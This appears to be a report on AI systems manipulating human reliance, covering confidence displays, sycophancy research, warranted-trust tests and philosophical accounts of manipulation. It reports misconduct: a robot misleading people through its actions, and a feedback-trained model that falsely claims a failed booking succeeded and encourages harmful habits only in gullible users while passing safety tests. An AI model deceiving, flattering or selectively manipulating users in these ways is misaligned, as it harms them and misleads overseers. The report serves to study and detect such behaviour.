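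The robot misleads the person through its actions, without saying anything false. This works because the person assumes that those actions are not meant to influence them.

In a second simulation, a person and a robot push a table towards a goal. The robot begins by pulling the table the wrong way, which convinces the person to take over. Both did better than when the robot simply pushed. When the simulated person did not learn from the robot's moves, the tactic could do worse than plain pushing.

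Losey and Sadigh then tested the idea on 10 volunteers who were balancing a simulated pendulum with a robot's help. In some trials, the robot unbalanced the pendulum at the start. The volunteers worked more in these trials, and the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time. They reported understanding the disruptive robot about as well as the one that did not unbalance the pendulum, but wrongly believed that the disruptive one was not trying to keep it upright. The researchers had scripted the disruption, so this study shows that such a tactic can mislead people. The simulations show that a robot can arrive at such a tactic by itself. The tactic was intended to help patients relearning to move an arm, who may do too little of the work if a robot helps too much.

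### Four axes of manipulation

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) sort the possible definitions of manipulation along four axes in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. The table applies these axes to two cases.

| Axis | Question | The 90% figure at the depot | The scouting robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Does the system score higher if it changes the person? | No, the developers chose the figure | Yes |
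| Intent | Does the system reason about how its behaviour serves its objective? | Only the developers did | Yes, it plans over the remaining sites |
| Covertness | Is the person unaware of how the system is trying to change them? | Yes | Yes |
| Harm | Is the person worse off than they would otherwise have been? | 30 fewer mistakes overall, but wrong on 42 more pumps that they had right | Better mission results, lower trust |

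The paper focuses on systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it. Its main concern therefore includes the version of the depot case in which the advisor learns what to display, but not the original.

Whether the technicians were harmed depends on what their results are compared with. They did better than with the true figure, but worse than if an honest display had persuaded them to follow the advisor every time. Carroll and colleagues consider covertness a likely requirement for manipulation. They call influence persuasion if people know about it and agree to it, and coercion if people know but do not agree.

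To find incentives, researchers use causal influence diagrams. These are graphs with nodes for the system's decisions, for the relevant facts about the world and for the reward, and arrows for what affects what. The system has an incentive to control some variable if a path runs from its decision to its reward through that variable. For an advisor trained on the team objective, the path is:

displayed figure → technician's reliance → final diagnosis → reward

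The path to the advisor's reward runs through the technicians' reliance, so the advisor has an incentive to change that reliance. If the developers rewarded only the accuracy of the recommendation, the path would go straight from the recommendation to the reward, and the incentive would disappear. They could also keep the team objective but remove the advisor's control over the display and show its measured success rate instead. Or they could train the advisor as if its output had no effect on the technicians.

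A diagram cannot distinguish manipulation from calibration, because an advisor that displayed its true record would also earn its reward through the technicians' reliance. An incentive does not prove that the system acts on it, since training may never find the rewarded behaviour. It can also be hard to choose the nodes when the variables are things like a person's beliefs and preferences.

### Whether manipulation needs intent

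Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They don't claim that the system has a mind, and they hold its designers responsible either way.

The main argument for requiring intent is that a system may mislead someone to its own benefit by accident, because systems try out actions partly at random during training. It seems odd to call a single random action manipulation. Some philosophical definitions require intent, as does American law on market manipulation.

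Researchers disagree about how to measure intent in an AI system. One proposal, modelled on criminal law, requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw it and benefited from it. The scouting robot meets all four conditions because its designers wrote out its model of the person. If a language model has a model of the person, it is hidden inside the network, so a definition that requires intent could fail to cover the systems that are hardest to inspect. British rules on market manipulation do not require intent. An intermediate position requires only that a human manipulator pursue an aim and be reckless about the means.

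The working definition of manipulation does not require intent, and accidents are no reason to add that requirement. We can exclude accidents, such as the random action, by asking whether training reinforced the behaviour because of its effect on people. Evidence of intent still helps predict what a system will do next. Another proposal in the literature defines an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. The depot could test for this by retraining the advisor with simulated technicians who grow suspicious of high figures. If the advisor then began to display 70%, it would be choosing the figure for its effect, and the developers could expect it to find other ways to produce that effect if they blocked this one.

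### Training on user approval

Chatbot companies know whether a user liked an answer, but seldom whether the user's final decision was right. A reward based on user approval lacks the check that the team objective has, because a user may approve of bad advice.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that failed. The simulated users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, which resembled therapy, some users approved when the model encouraged harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users did so,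 the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits and to behave properly with everyone else.

The 2% were fairly easy to spot, because the researchers had written hints of gullibility or dependence into their backgrounds. But the countermeasures worked poorly. Mixing in safety training hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having another model filter the training conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

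A milder version happened in a real product when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company admitted that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

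*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how training can make a model agree more often with users' mistakes. Preference training uses a reward model, which learns from people's choices between answers to predict which answer they would prefer. In an idealised version of the training, each answer's probability is multiplied by e^(wr), where r is its reward and w the strength of training, and the results are rescaled to total 1. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time, and the reward is 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting the user. With w = 1, the model ends up agreeing 54% of the time. A model that never agreed before training would still never agree. Shapira and colleagues used publicly available reward models to score agreeing and correcting answers to questions that contained a user's mistake. Agreeing answers had the higher average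 reward on roughly 30–40% of questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made a model more likely to agree on these questions and less likely to agree on the rest, so the same kind of pressure can also make an advisor more honest.

Whether people prefer unwarranted agreement seems to depend on who is choosing. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded answers in three sets of human preference data. People chose the more agreeable answer more often, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and this preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid moral claims, visitors to a public comparison site favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators recruited in five countries slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

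Preference training may not be the main source of the problem. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three families of open models, using three benchmarks. Before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after it. Preference training raised the score in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The models had learned most of the behaviour by imitating text and example answers, so an advisor can flatter people without ever having been rewarded for it. This does not contradict Williams and colleagues, who trained a model over many rounds on its users' reactions.

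It can also start to do so after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question and found that inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 points across 14 models. Nobody had retrained the models, so an auditor who examined only their training rewards would have missed the change.

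## Testing whether the influence tracks the advisor's accuracy

An advisor can change how much people rely on it even if its training never rewarded this, so looking for incentives is not enough. The most direct test of the influence itself is to make the advisor more or less accurate and see whether people's reliance changes accordingly.

This test rests on the strict definition of warranted trust that Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) give in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They call an AI system trustworthy with respect to a contract, meaning a stated or implied promise about what it will do, if it can keep that promise. For the system's trustworthiness to cause a person's trust, it must be possible, at least in theory, to change that trust by changing the system's ability to keep the contract.

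Their example is an AI model with a polished interface. Good interfaces and good models often go together because companies with large budgets tend to build both. But if a user trusts the model because of its interface, that trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent, because making the model worse would not reduce it.

Trust can therefore be at the right level and still be unwarranted. Suppose the depot's technicians, who see a single confidence figure, follow every recommendation because the screen looks professional. Following every recommendation is the appropriate level of reliance for them. Then a software update cuts the advisor's accuracy to 60%. The technicians would get 700 of 1,000 pumps right by ignoring the advisor, but the screen looks the same, so they keep following the advisor and get 600 right. Measuring their reliance before the update would not have revealed a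 problem.

### From the definition to a test

Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring people's trust in a system, changing how trustworthy the system really is, and measuring trust again. Researchers can handicap the system, improve it or replace it with an oracle that is always right. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the trust was warranted. The same steps work for reliance.

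The contract has to be explicit, because an advisor can keep one promise and break another. For example, it can be right on 80% of pumps without being usually right when it shows high confidence. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that is right only half the time on a yes/no question, no better than a coin toss. If an explanation shows people the kinds of cases on which the model is usually right, they can still sensibly trust it on those.

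Whoever runs the test also has to decide what else may change along with the advisor. This matters for the developers' claim that their inflated figure tracks accuracy. The depot could check that claim by cutting the advisor's accuracy to 60% without telling the developers. If the display still shows 90% and reliance stays at 80%, the technicians get 620 pumps right, 80 fewer than they would alone.

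Suppose software sets the figure by adding ten percentage points to the advisor's recent success rate. When that rate falls to 60%, the display drops to 70%, and reliance presumably drops too. This display passes the test although every number it shows is false. The technicians may still follow the advisor too often, because 70% makes it look as accurate as they are. The test detects whether reliance responds to accuracy, but reliance can respond and still be at the wrong level.

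Tone can also pass the test. If an advisor sounds more hesitant when its evidence is thin, a less accurate advisor will sound hesitant more often, and people will follow it less. Its tone then carries information about its accuracy, unlike a polished interface.

### Two ways to improve a technician's results

The technician who sees high- and low-confidence labels is a harder case because two very different influences can both improve the results. Suppose the depot separately tries two interventions to improve on this technician's 70 correct decisions in 100 disagreements.

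Intervention A adds a plain note beside the advice with its record in past disagreements, where high-confidence advice was right 90% of the time and low-confidence advice 40% of the time. The technician starts to follow the high-confidence advice and override the rest. Intervention B makes the tone more persuasive by using more forceful wording, while the recommendations and labels stay the same. The technician gives way more often.

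| Per 100 disagreements | Original | A: plain note | B: persuasive tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 50 of 70 | 54 of 70 | 63 of 70 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 10 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Reliance level | 60% | 60% | 84% |
| Discrimination | 38 points | 57 points | 20 points |
| Correct decisions | 70 | 78 | 72 |
| *If the advisor is later right in only 40:* | | | |
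| Reliance level | 49% | 43% | 78% |
| Correct decisions | 69 | 79 | 54 |

Both interventions beat the original 70. A depot that counted only how often technicians accept the advice would prefer B, because A does not change the reliance level. But only A helps the technician tell right advice from wrong, and B makes them worse at it. A removes all of the discrimination loss, while B leaves a reliance loss of 60% because the technician now follows too much low-confidence advice.

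The gap between the two follow rates also determines how reliance responds when the advisor changes. Let q be the share of disagreements in which the advisor is right, and let f_R and f_W be the shares of right and wrong recommendations that the technician follows. Then

reliance level = q × f_R + (1 − q) × f_W = f_W + q(f_R − f_W)

The term in the last bracket is discrimination. If q falls by 10 points and the technician's follow rates stay the same, reliance falls by 5.7 points under A but by 2 points under B. Discrimination is therefore the rate at which reliance changes with accuracy, as long as the follow rates stay the same.

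The bottom rows of the table show what happens if the advisor is later right in only 40 of 100 disagreements. The technician could get 60 right by ignoring it. They get about 69 with the original follow rates and about 79 with the note, but only 54 with the persuasive tone, which is worse than having no advisor. The persuasive tone (B) improves on the original follow rates only while the advisor is right in more than about 66% of disagreements, so better outcomes alone do not show that an influence calibrates reliance.

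The result for A also assumes that the labels still separate right advice from wrong as well as they did before, since it holds the follow rates fixed. Suppose instead that the depot starts repairing a new make of pump, on which the advisor is right in 40% of disagreements whatever the label on its advice. A technician who kept following the high-confidence advice would get only 48 right. The note would then be false, and the depot would need to update it. Reliance under A can track the advisor's accuracy only as well as the labels and the note do.

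Real people may not use a note as neatly as this technician does. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK rated 15 predictions from a model that detects skin cancer. Some participants first saw examples of confident predictions, others saw unconfident ones or both, and one group also learned that small distortions such as blurring could change the predictions a lot. Only this warning reliably affected how well people's ratings of individual predictions matched the model's performance. The match did not improve over the 15 cases.

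The researchers also gave participants different sets of cases, on which the model did better or worse, which is a mild version of changing its accuracy. On average, the set explained about 31% of the variation in the distance between people's trust in the predictions and the model's actual performance, and the introductory information explained about 3% more. Ventura and colleagues infer that participants noticed differences in quality, but this distance would vary even if everyone gave the same rating, because actual performance differs between the sets. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves, which suggests that trust followed accuracy weakly at best. The study also measured reported trust, not whether people would have acted on the predictions.

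### Exaggerating confidence on purpose

The depot's inflated figure resembles the advice in experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues, who used a model of human behaviour to work out how much to exaggerate it. Participants recruited online answered each question by moving a pointer along a scale between two possible answers, closer to one end the surer they were. They then saw the advice marked on the same scale and could move their pointer again. The advice stood in for an AI's but was the average answer of earlier participants. People were told that it was right about 80% of the time, but they got no feedback on individual questions.

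The four tasks, of 32 questions each, were to identify the art period of a painting, the American city in a photograph, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, and a person's income level from census data. In the first round, people moved their pointer only about half the time after seeing the advice, so the researchers modelled the response in two stages. An activation model predicts whether a person will move the pointer, and an integration model predicts how far. Both are small neural networks whose inputs include the person's initial confidence, the confidence of the advice, whether the two agree, and details such as age and education.

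According to the activation model, people are most likely to respond when the advice is confidently wrong. Most people start with the right answer, so wrong advice usually contradicts them.

Next, the researchers looked for the display that would lead to the best final answers. For the recommended answer, let A be the logarithm of the odds that it is right. Then

displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(αA + β))

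With α = 1 and β = 0, the display shows the original confidence. A larger α makes the displayed confidence rise faster as the original rises, and β sets its minimum. With α = 1 and β = 1, 60% appears as 80%, 80% appears as 92%, and 50%, no better than a coin toss, appears as 73%. The recommended answer never changes, and higher original confidence always gives higher displayed confidence. The researchers chose the α and β for which their behaviour model predicted the most accurate final answers. The chosen β was large, so even the least certain advice looked fairly confident.

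They then assigned 50 new American participants per task to see either the original or the altered confidence. The altered confidence improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks, and the gains were larger for art and cities, where the advice was better. They repeated these two tasks with 50 British participants each, without refitting the display.

| Task | People alone, first round | Advice | UK gain from altered confidence |
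|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 63.7% right | 90.1% right | 8.5 points |
| Cities | 70.7% right | 87.5% right | 1.7 points |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% right | 78.1% right | Not tested |
| Census | 70.1% right | 78.1% right | Not tested |

The average gain in the UK was 5.2 points, and the improvement across both countries was statistically significant. The pattern fits the formula for team accuracy, since the advice was 26 points better than people on art but only 5 points better on sarcasm.

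This does not show that people relied on the advice more when it was more likely to be right. In the UK, the altered display made people respond to the advice more often, by 17 percentage points on cities and 10 on art, although the advice was slightly better on art. Vodrahalli and colleagues do not report separately how often people followed right and wrong advice, so we cannot calculate discrimination.

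Their simulations come closer to the warranted-trust test because they kept the altered display and changed the accuracy of the advice. The display raised final accuracy by 3.1 points when the advice was right 85% of the time, by 1.9 points at 79%, and by 0.7 at 75%. The boost to people's response rate shrank much less, from 11 points to 8, so the simulated people kept responding to the exaggeration after most of its benefit had gone.

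In a small additional experiment, about 100 people answered the art questions. Some saw the same high confidence beside every recommendation, which gave them no clue about which advice was wrong. After adjusting for people's first answers, advice improved accuracy by 29.1 points with this constant display, 28.5 points with the fitted one and 19.0 points with the original confidence. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the experiment can't distinguish the first two figures. But the result suggests that most of the benefit came from pushing people towards advice that was right 90% of the time, and little from helping them choose when to follow it.

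Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that their AI can mislead people and write that the method is not currently suitable for practical use. They wanted to show that designers should take people's behaviour into account. They also acknowledge that the advice was generally better than the participants' own judgements, that they did not test experts, and that people might adapt to the exaggeration over time. The last point matters most at the depot, where technicians see the same advisor every day and eventually learn which side of the pump was faulty.

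### Later studies of displayed confidence

Later researchers have mostly extended or challenged this result with different designs. The strongest support for the idea that people misread probabilities comes from Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*. They used prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make risky choices, which includes a curve that converts a stated probability p into the probability people act on:

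w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, the value the researchers used, a stated 80% feels like about 68%. A display would need to show about 91% to feel like 80%. On this theory, the depot's 90% gives technicians nearly the right impression.

Nizri and colleagues tested such a correction on rain forecasts with 150 people and on loan repayment forecasts with 175. Ordinary confidence calibration cut the expected calibration error of the rain forecasts from 0.089 to 0.008, but it hardly changed how closely people's decisions followed the forecasts. When the researchers also adjusted the figures for the curve, decisions followed the forecasts significantly more closely, though people's reported trust did not change. This only partly supports the developers' defence, because people relying more on a forecast doesn't necessarily mean their decisions were better. Also, the value of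 γ came from a general survey, so it may not describe how pump technicians read a percentage.

The same study comes close to testing warranted trust. One group saw similar adjusted figures, but the researchers chose the outcomes at random, so the forecasts were useless. People in this group followed the forecasts less closely and reported the least trust. So their reliance responded to accuracy, at least when they saw the outcome straight after each forecast. Such feedback may be essential, since Jones and colleagues found that reliance on a chatbot followed its accuracy only when people got feedback.

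Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, found that overstated confidence made an AI's advice less helpful. They had 126 people identify cities in photographs with an AI that was right 70% of the time and whose average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People who saw the overconfident version adopted its advice more often than those who saw the calibrated one (70% against 57%) and accepted wrong advice more often (41% against 28%). Advice improved their accuracy by 7.2 points, compared with 11.9 points for the calibrated version. Only 26% of them recognised that the AI was overconfident.

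The difference from the earlier gains may come from the quality of the advice, since relying more on the advisor helps less when it is right 70% of the time than when it is right 90% of the time. Understating confidence did not help either, and the gain there was 6.5 points.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told people when the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback during practice. Most people then recognised the problem. Those with the overconfident AI accepted less wrong advice, but they also rejected more right advice, and their results did not improve overall. A warning that confidence figures are unreliable can evidently reduce reliance on right and wrong advice alike. Intervention A differs because its note shows the technician how often each label was right, which gives them a reason to follow some of the advice more.

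In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) present their experiment as a partial reply to the case for exaggeration. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with simulated advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence. The advice was right on 10 of the puzzles. People in a pilot study had solved only about 26% without advice. The label matched the advice's accuracy on 8 puzzles (high when right, low when wrong) and was reversed on 7. The other 5 were labelled medium.

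Advice improved accuracy by 20 points where the label fitted and by 2 points where it did not. When the label was misleading, people were more likely to abandon a right answer to follow wrong advice, and much more likely to reject right advice when their first answer was wrong.

This distortion is harsher than the one Vodrahalli and colleagues applied. Their display exaggerated confidence, but more confident advice still looked more confident, whereas the misleading labels here reversed the order. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about exaggeration alone and better evidence about how people treat labels. The high and low labels pointed the right way on only 8 of the session's 15 puzzles, so someone who knew this would have mostly ignored them, but participants were clearly influenced by them.

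Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people may have sensed when a label was misleading, because they rated the advice as more useful when the label fitted (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). The difference is small. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the effects may come from the puzzles themselves.

### When accurate confidence is not enough

In these results, accurate figures are sometimes of little use to the people who see them. One explanation is that a figure can be accurate on average but wrong for the person reading it. Suppose the advisor recommends "electrical" for two pumps, shows 80% for each, and is right about 80% of such recommendations. The technician is guessing about the first pump but has heard a bearing grinding inside the second and is sure its fault is mechanical. The advisor is much more likely to be wrong about the second pump.

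Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, studied this problem in a card game with 703 people. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's confidence that it was red and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated, but the researchers varied which cards players saw so that the players' own confidence fitted the AI's better in some groups than in others. The fit is good if red becomes more likely whenever both the player and the AI are more confident of red. Among players whose first guess was poor, those in the groups with a good fit ended up choosing the better colour at least 15 percentage points more often.

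For a fourth group, the researchers adjusted the AI's confidence so that it was accurate whatever the player's own confidence. This cut the largest misfit from 0.20 to 0.12, but players chose the better colour only about 2 percentage points more often. Changing what players saw of the pile made larger differences, which a designer usually cannot do.

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) uses this theory to explain why better confidence calibration has not reliably improved people's decisions. It also cites a proof that, apart from trivial cases, no fixed rule for combining two calibrated forecasts can guarantee a result at least as good as the worse forecaster's.

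The adjustment suggests an honest alternative for the depot. The advisor is right on 80% of all pumps but on only 63% of those where it disagrees with the technician, and the display could show the 63% figure whenever the two disagree. That figure is accurate, helps the technician decide whether to switch, and would fall if the advisor got worse. It is uncertain whether showing it would raise reliance, since 63% looks less impressive than 80% to anyone who does not realise that their own answer is right only 37% of the time in these cases.

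### Explanations that raise reliance on right and wrong advice

Intervention B resembles an experiment in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026). The experiment had 320 people judge from short profiles either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 67% to 76% of the time. One group saw the prediction alone. The others also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. Each person answered 20 questions and learned the right answer after each one.

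The researchers had announced their main analyses in advance. They expected more persuasive explanations to raise reliance and lower accuracy. Explanations affected how often people followed the predictions, but the neutral ones produced the clearest increase. The somewhat persuasive ones produced an increase that was only marginally significant, and the extremely persuasive ones had no significant effect. Neither people's accuracy nor the match between their confidence and their accuracy differed detectably between the four conditions.

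To find out why extra reliance had not improved accuracy, Marusich and colleagues ran exploratory analyses, which are weaker evidence because they were not planned in advance. People who saw the prediction alone followed it noticeably more often when it was right than when it was wrong. With explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some cases more. The paper describes this pattern from a graph and reports no significance test. Two other exploratory findings are consistent with this pattern. People took longest to decide after extremely persuasive explanations, and fewer people outperformed the AI with either persuasive style (23% and 24%) than with the prediction alone or a neutral explanation (30% and 31%), though this last difference was not statistically significant.

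Measured accuracy did not change, but there may still have been a small benefit. If an AI is right 70% of the time and people follow it 5 percentage points more often, whether or not it is right in the case at hand, their accuracy rises by only 2 points, which could easily go undetected in an experiment of this size. Like B's gain, this one would disappear once the AI got worse. The neutral explanations raised reliance most, so a designer can produce this effect without trying to persuade anyone.

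### Where the test does not apply

The warranted-trust test requires someone to know what a better or worse advisor would be. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers often use calibrated trust where this condition isn't met. They describe a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches and asks an AI for advice. The AI correctly recommends the shorter path, but the hiker finds no trees for shelter there, slips on the wet ground and is injured. Researchers could make the AI worse at measuring paths and see whether hikers stopped following it. This would test whether hikers' trust in its distances was warranted, but not whether distance was the right thing to ask about.

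Similarly, the depot's advisor may be right that the fault is electrical when the better decision is to scrap the pump, and no experiment on its diagnoses would reveal this.

Benk and Sokol also point out that the test needs a stable standard for judging advice. An advisor can change that standard by changing a person's goals or preferences. If a chatbot persuades someone that career success matters more than they thought, they may then see its advice to take a promotion as good. Researchers who wanted to handicap this chatbot would not know which advice to make worse.

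They do not reject calibrated trust for well-defined problems. Researchers could still run the test on the factual parts of personal advice, for example by having a chatbot give wrong answers about how much travel the new job involves.

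## Testing whether the influence exploits biases

A cue can track the advisor's accuracy and still influence technicians through a mistake in their reasoning. For example, if a display always adds ten percentage points to the advisor's real success rate, technicians who rely on it are acting on a false number. Judging an influence therefore also requires asking how it works.

Finding that a display relies on a bias is not enough to show that it manipulates people, because almost any display relies on some predictable human error and not all displays are manipulative. Philosophers have several accounts of manipulation, and the same cue often counts as manipulative under one account but not another.

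### Five accounts of manipulation

*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) questions what may be the dominant view, that a manipulator intentionally bypasses or subverts the target's ability to reason. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) repeats a story in which reason plays no part. The psychologist B. F. Skinner's students supposedly paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. An advisor would do something similar if its screen flashed the word "electrical" too briefly for technicians to notice, assuming such flashes worked. If manipulation must bypass reason entirely, though, the inflated 90% figure is not manipulation, because technicians notice it and weigh it against their own judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this strict account also excludes guilt trips, gaslighting and most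 other things people ordinarily call manipulation.

Widening the account to cover every non-rational influence makes it too broad. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs would then be manipulative, and so would dressing up for a job interview, which gives the employer very little information about the candidate's ordinary habits. A tidy screen can similarly make an advisor look good while giving users little information about the quality of its advice.

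Some philosophers have therefore defined manipulation as damaging people's reason rather than bypassing it. On Massimo Renzo's version, manipulators turn people's ability to respond to reasons against them, so that the people manipulated either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. This fits the depot case well. The technicians had a good reason to follow the advisor more often, since it was usually right when they disagreed with it, but they did so because of a made-up number. The working definition is an account of this kind, since it includes a clause about impairing a person's reasoning. It doesn't settle whether the reasons that count are those a person would have if they knew all the facts or those they have given what they know.

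Noggle's 1996 paper treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of their ideals. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters most for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. An advisor could violate each of these ideals. The 90% figure gives technicians a false belief, bold type on the symptoms that support the recommendation misdirects their attention, and an alarm-red warning about a minor fault makes them more afraid than they should be. But if the advisor asks "Are you sure?" five times whenever a technician overrides it, the technician may give in without believing anything false, so this cue doesn't count as manipulation on the trickery account. Nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail are the standard counterexamples to that account.

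Defenders of the trickery account also disagree about whether a mental state must really be faulty or whether it is enough that the manipulator thinks it is. If people read probabilities as lower than they are, as the developers' best defence assumes, the technicians have a false belief about the number but an accurate sense of how good the advisor is. Anne Barnhill adds that the lapse must typically be against the person's own interest. This condition might clear the developers of manipulation altogether, because their technicians made fewer mistakes.

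Other philosophers explain manipulation in terms of pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes it clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course but takes it to please the doctor. Faden, Beauchamp and King call this manipulation because it lies between persuasion and coercion. On this account, the repeated "Are you sure?" is manipulation, and so would be a screen that reported every override to the manager. The 90% figure is not, because a technician faces no penalty for ignoring it. Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello* is a counterexample to the view that all manipulation involves pressure, since he ruins Othello with false suspicions and hardly needs to press him. Most philosophers who write about pressure accept this and claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

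Noggle has since tried to explain trickery and pressure with a single theory, in a 2025 book and in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (Noggle, 2026), which discusses the theory's four main elements. On this account, manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which can be a faulty mental state, as before, or a choice that goes against the person's own better judgement. A technician who gives in at the fifth prompt, still convinced that the fault is mechanical, makes the second kind of mistake. It is less clear whether pressure always works through weakness of will. Someone who gives way to a sulking friend may sensibly have decided that the friendship matters more.

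*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that intentionally exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making, in a way the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The 90% figure fits this definition if the technicians can't easily discover that it is false, but the nagging prompts don't because they are obvious.

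The best-known objection is that people can manipulate each other openly. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* borrows an example from Barnhill in which a father keeps telling his daughter that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes to New York. She may know exactly what he is doing, but she still feels guilty and cancels the trip. Klenk also describes a marketing expert nearing 30 who sees more and more advertisements for baby products, understands why, and still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

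Klenk also objects that if manipulation is defined as hidden influence, an influence stops being manipulation as soon as the target sees through it. A technician who opened the log and found the real 80% would not count as manipulated, although the developers had treated that technician like the others. The definition could also encourage companies to train their users to be more alert instead of changing their own behaviour. Susser and colleagues can partly answer this, since they write that attempted concealment is central to manipulation and that the target's unawareness makes the attempt succeed.

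Klenk's own view is that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons that person may have to do so. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) renames the view "indifference", because a manipulator may choose the method with great care. This version also covers systems that intend nothing, such as a video recommender whose function is to keep people watching and whose design does nothing to favour videos they have good reason to watch.

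On Klenk's account, even true statements can be manipulative. Klenk borrows Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because such arguments happen to win votes. Similarly, the depot's advisor, trained purely to raise acceptance, might learn to show technicians its true record because they then accept more advice. That would be manipulation on Klenk's account, but a note with the same wording would not be if the depot wrote it to help technicians see when the advisor is usually wrong.

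The drawback of this view is its breadth. Parents who get a small child into a coat by whatever method works are manipulators, and so are officials who put a pension scheme's "yes" box first because more people then join. Klenk accepts this and treats manipulation as a neutral description that leaves open whether the act was wrong, but concedes that it remains a challenge to avoid classifying generative AI as manipulative too broadly. To apply the idea, Klenk suggests comparing the method used with the one somebody would have chosen to reveal reasons. For the depot's developers, that method would have been to show the true 80%, or better, the advisor's record in disagreements.

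The table applies the five accounts to the same displays, taking the strict version of bypassing reason.

| Display | Bypasses reason | Trickery | Pressure | Hidden | Indifferent to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Electrical" flashes too briefly to notice | Yes | Probably | No | Yes | Yes |
| 90% in place of 80% | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Are you sure?" five times at each override | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
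| True record, chosen only to raise acceptance | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| True record, written to inform | No | No | No | No | No |

Some philosophers have concluded from disagreements like these that no definition will work. Shlomo Cohen identifies manipulation by its resemblance to clear cases, with no sharp boundary. Barnhill argues that, for many purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than picking out the feature that provoked the charge of manipulation and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem.

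That is good advice for anyone reviewing an advisor. The reviewer can ask of each cue which mistake, if any, produces its effect, and whether the cue leaves people worse at weighing what the advisor says. The display and experiments with users are often enough to answer this. Klenk's question of why the cue is there is harder for an outsider, because the answer may be in training records that only the developer has.

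### How biases raise reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's recommendation more weight than its record justifies, often by letting it replace one's own checking. Checking takes effort and usually finds no error, so people check less and miss the cases in which the machine is wrong. In an early study by Parasuraman and colleagues, people kept relying on an automated engine monitor even after a simulated catastrophic failure.

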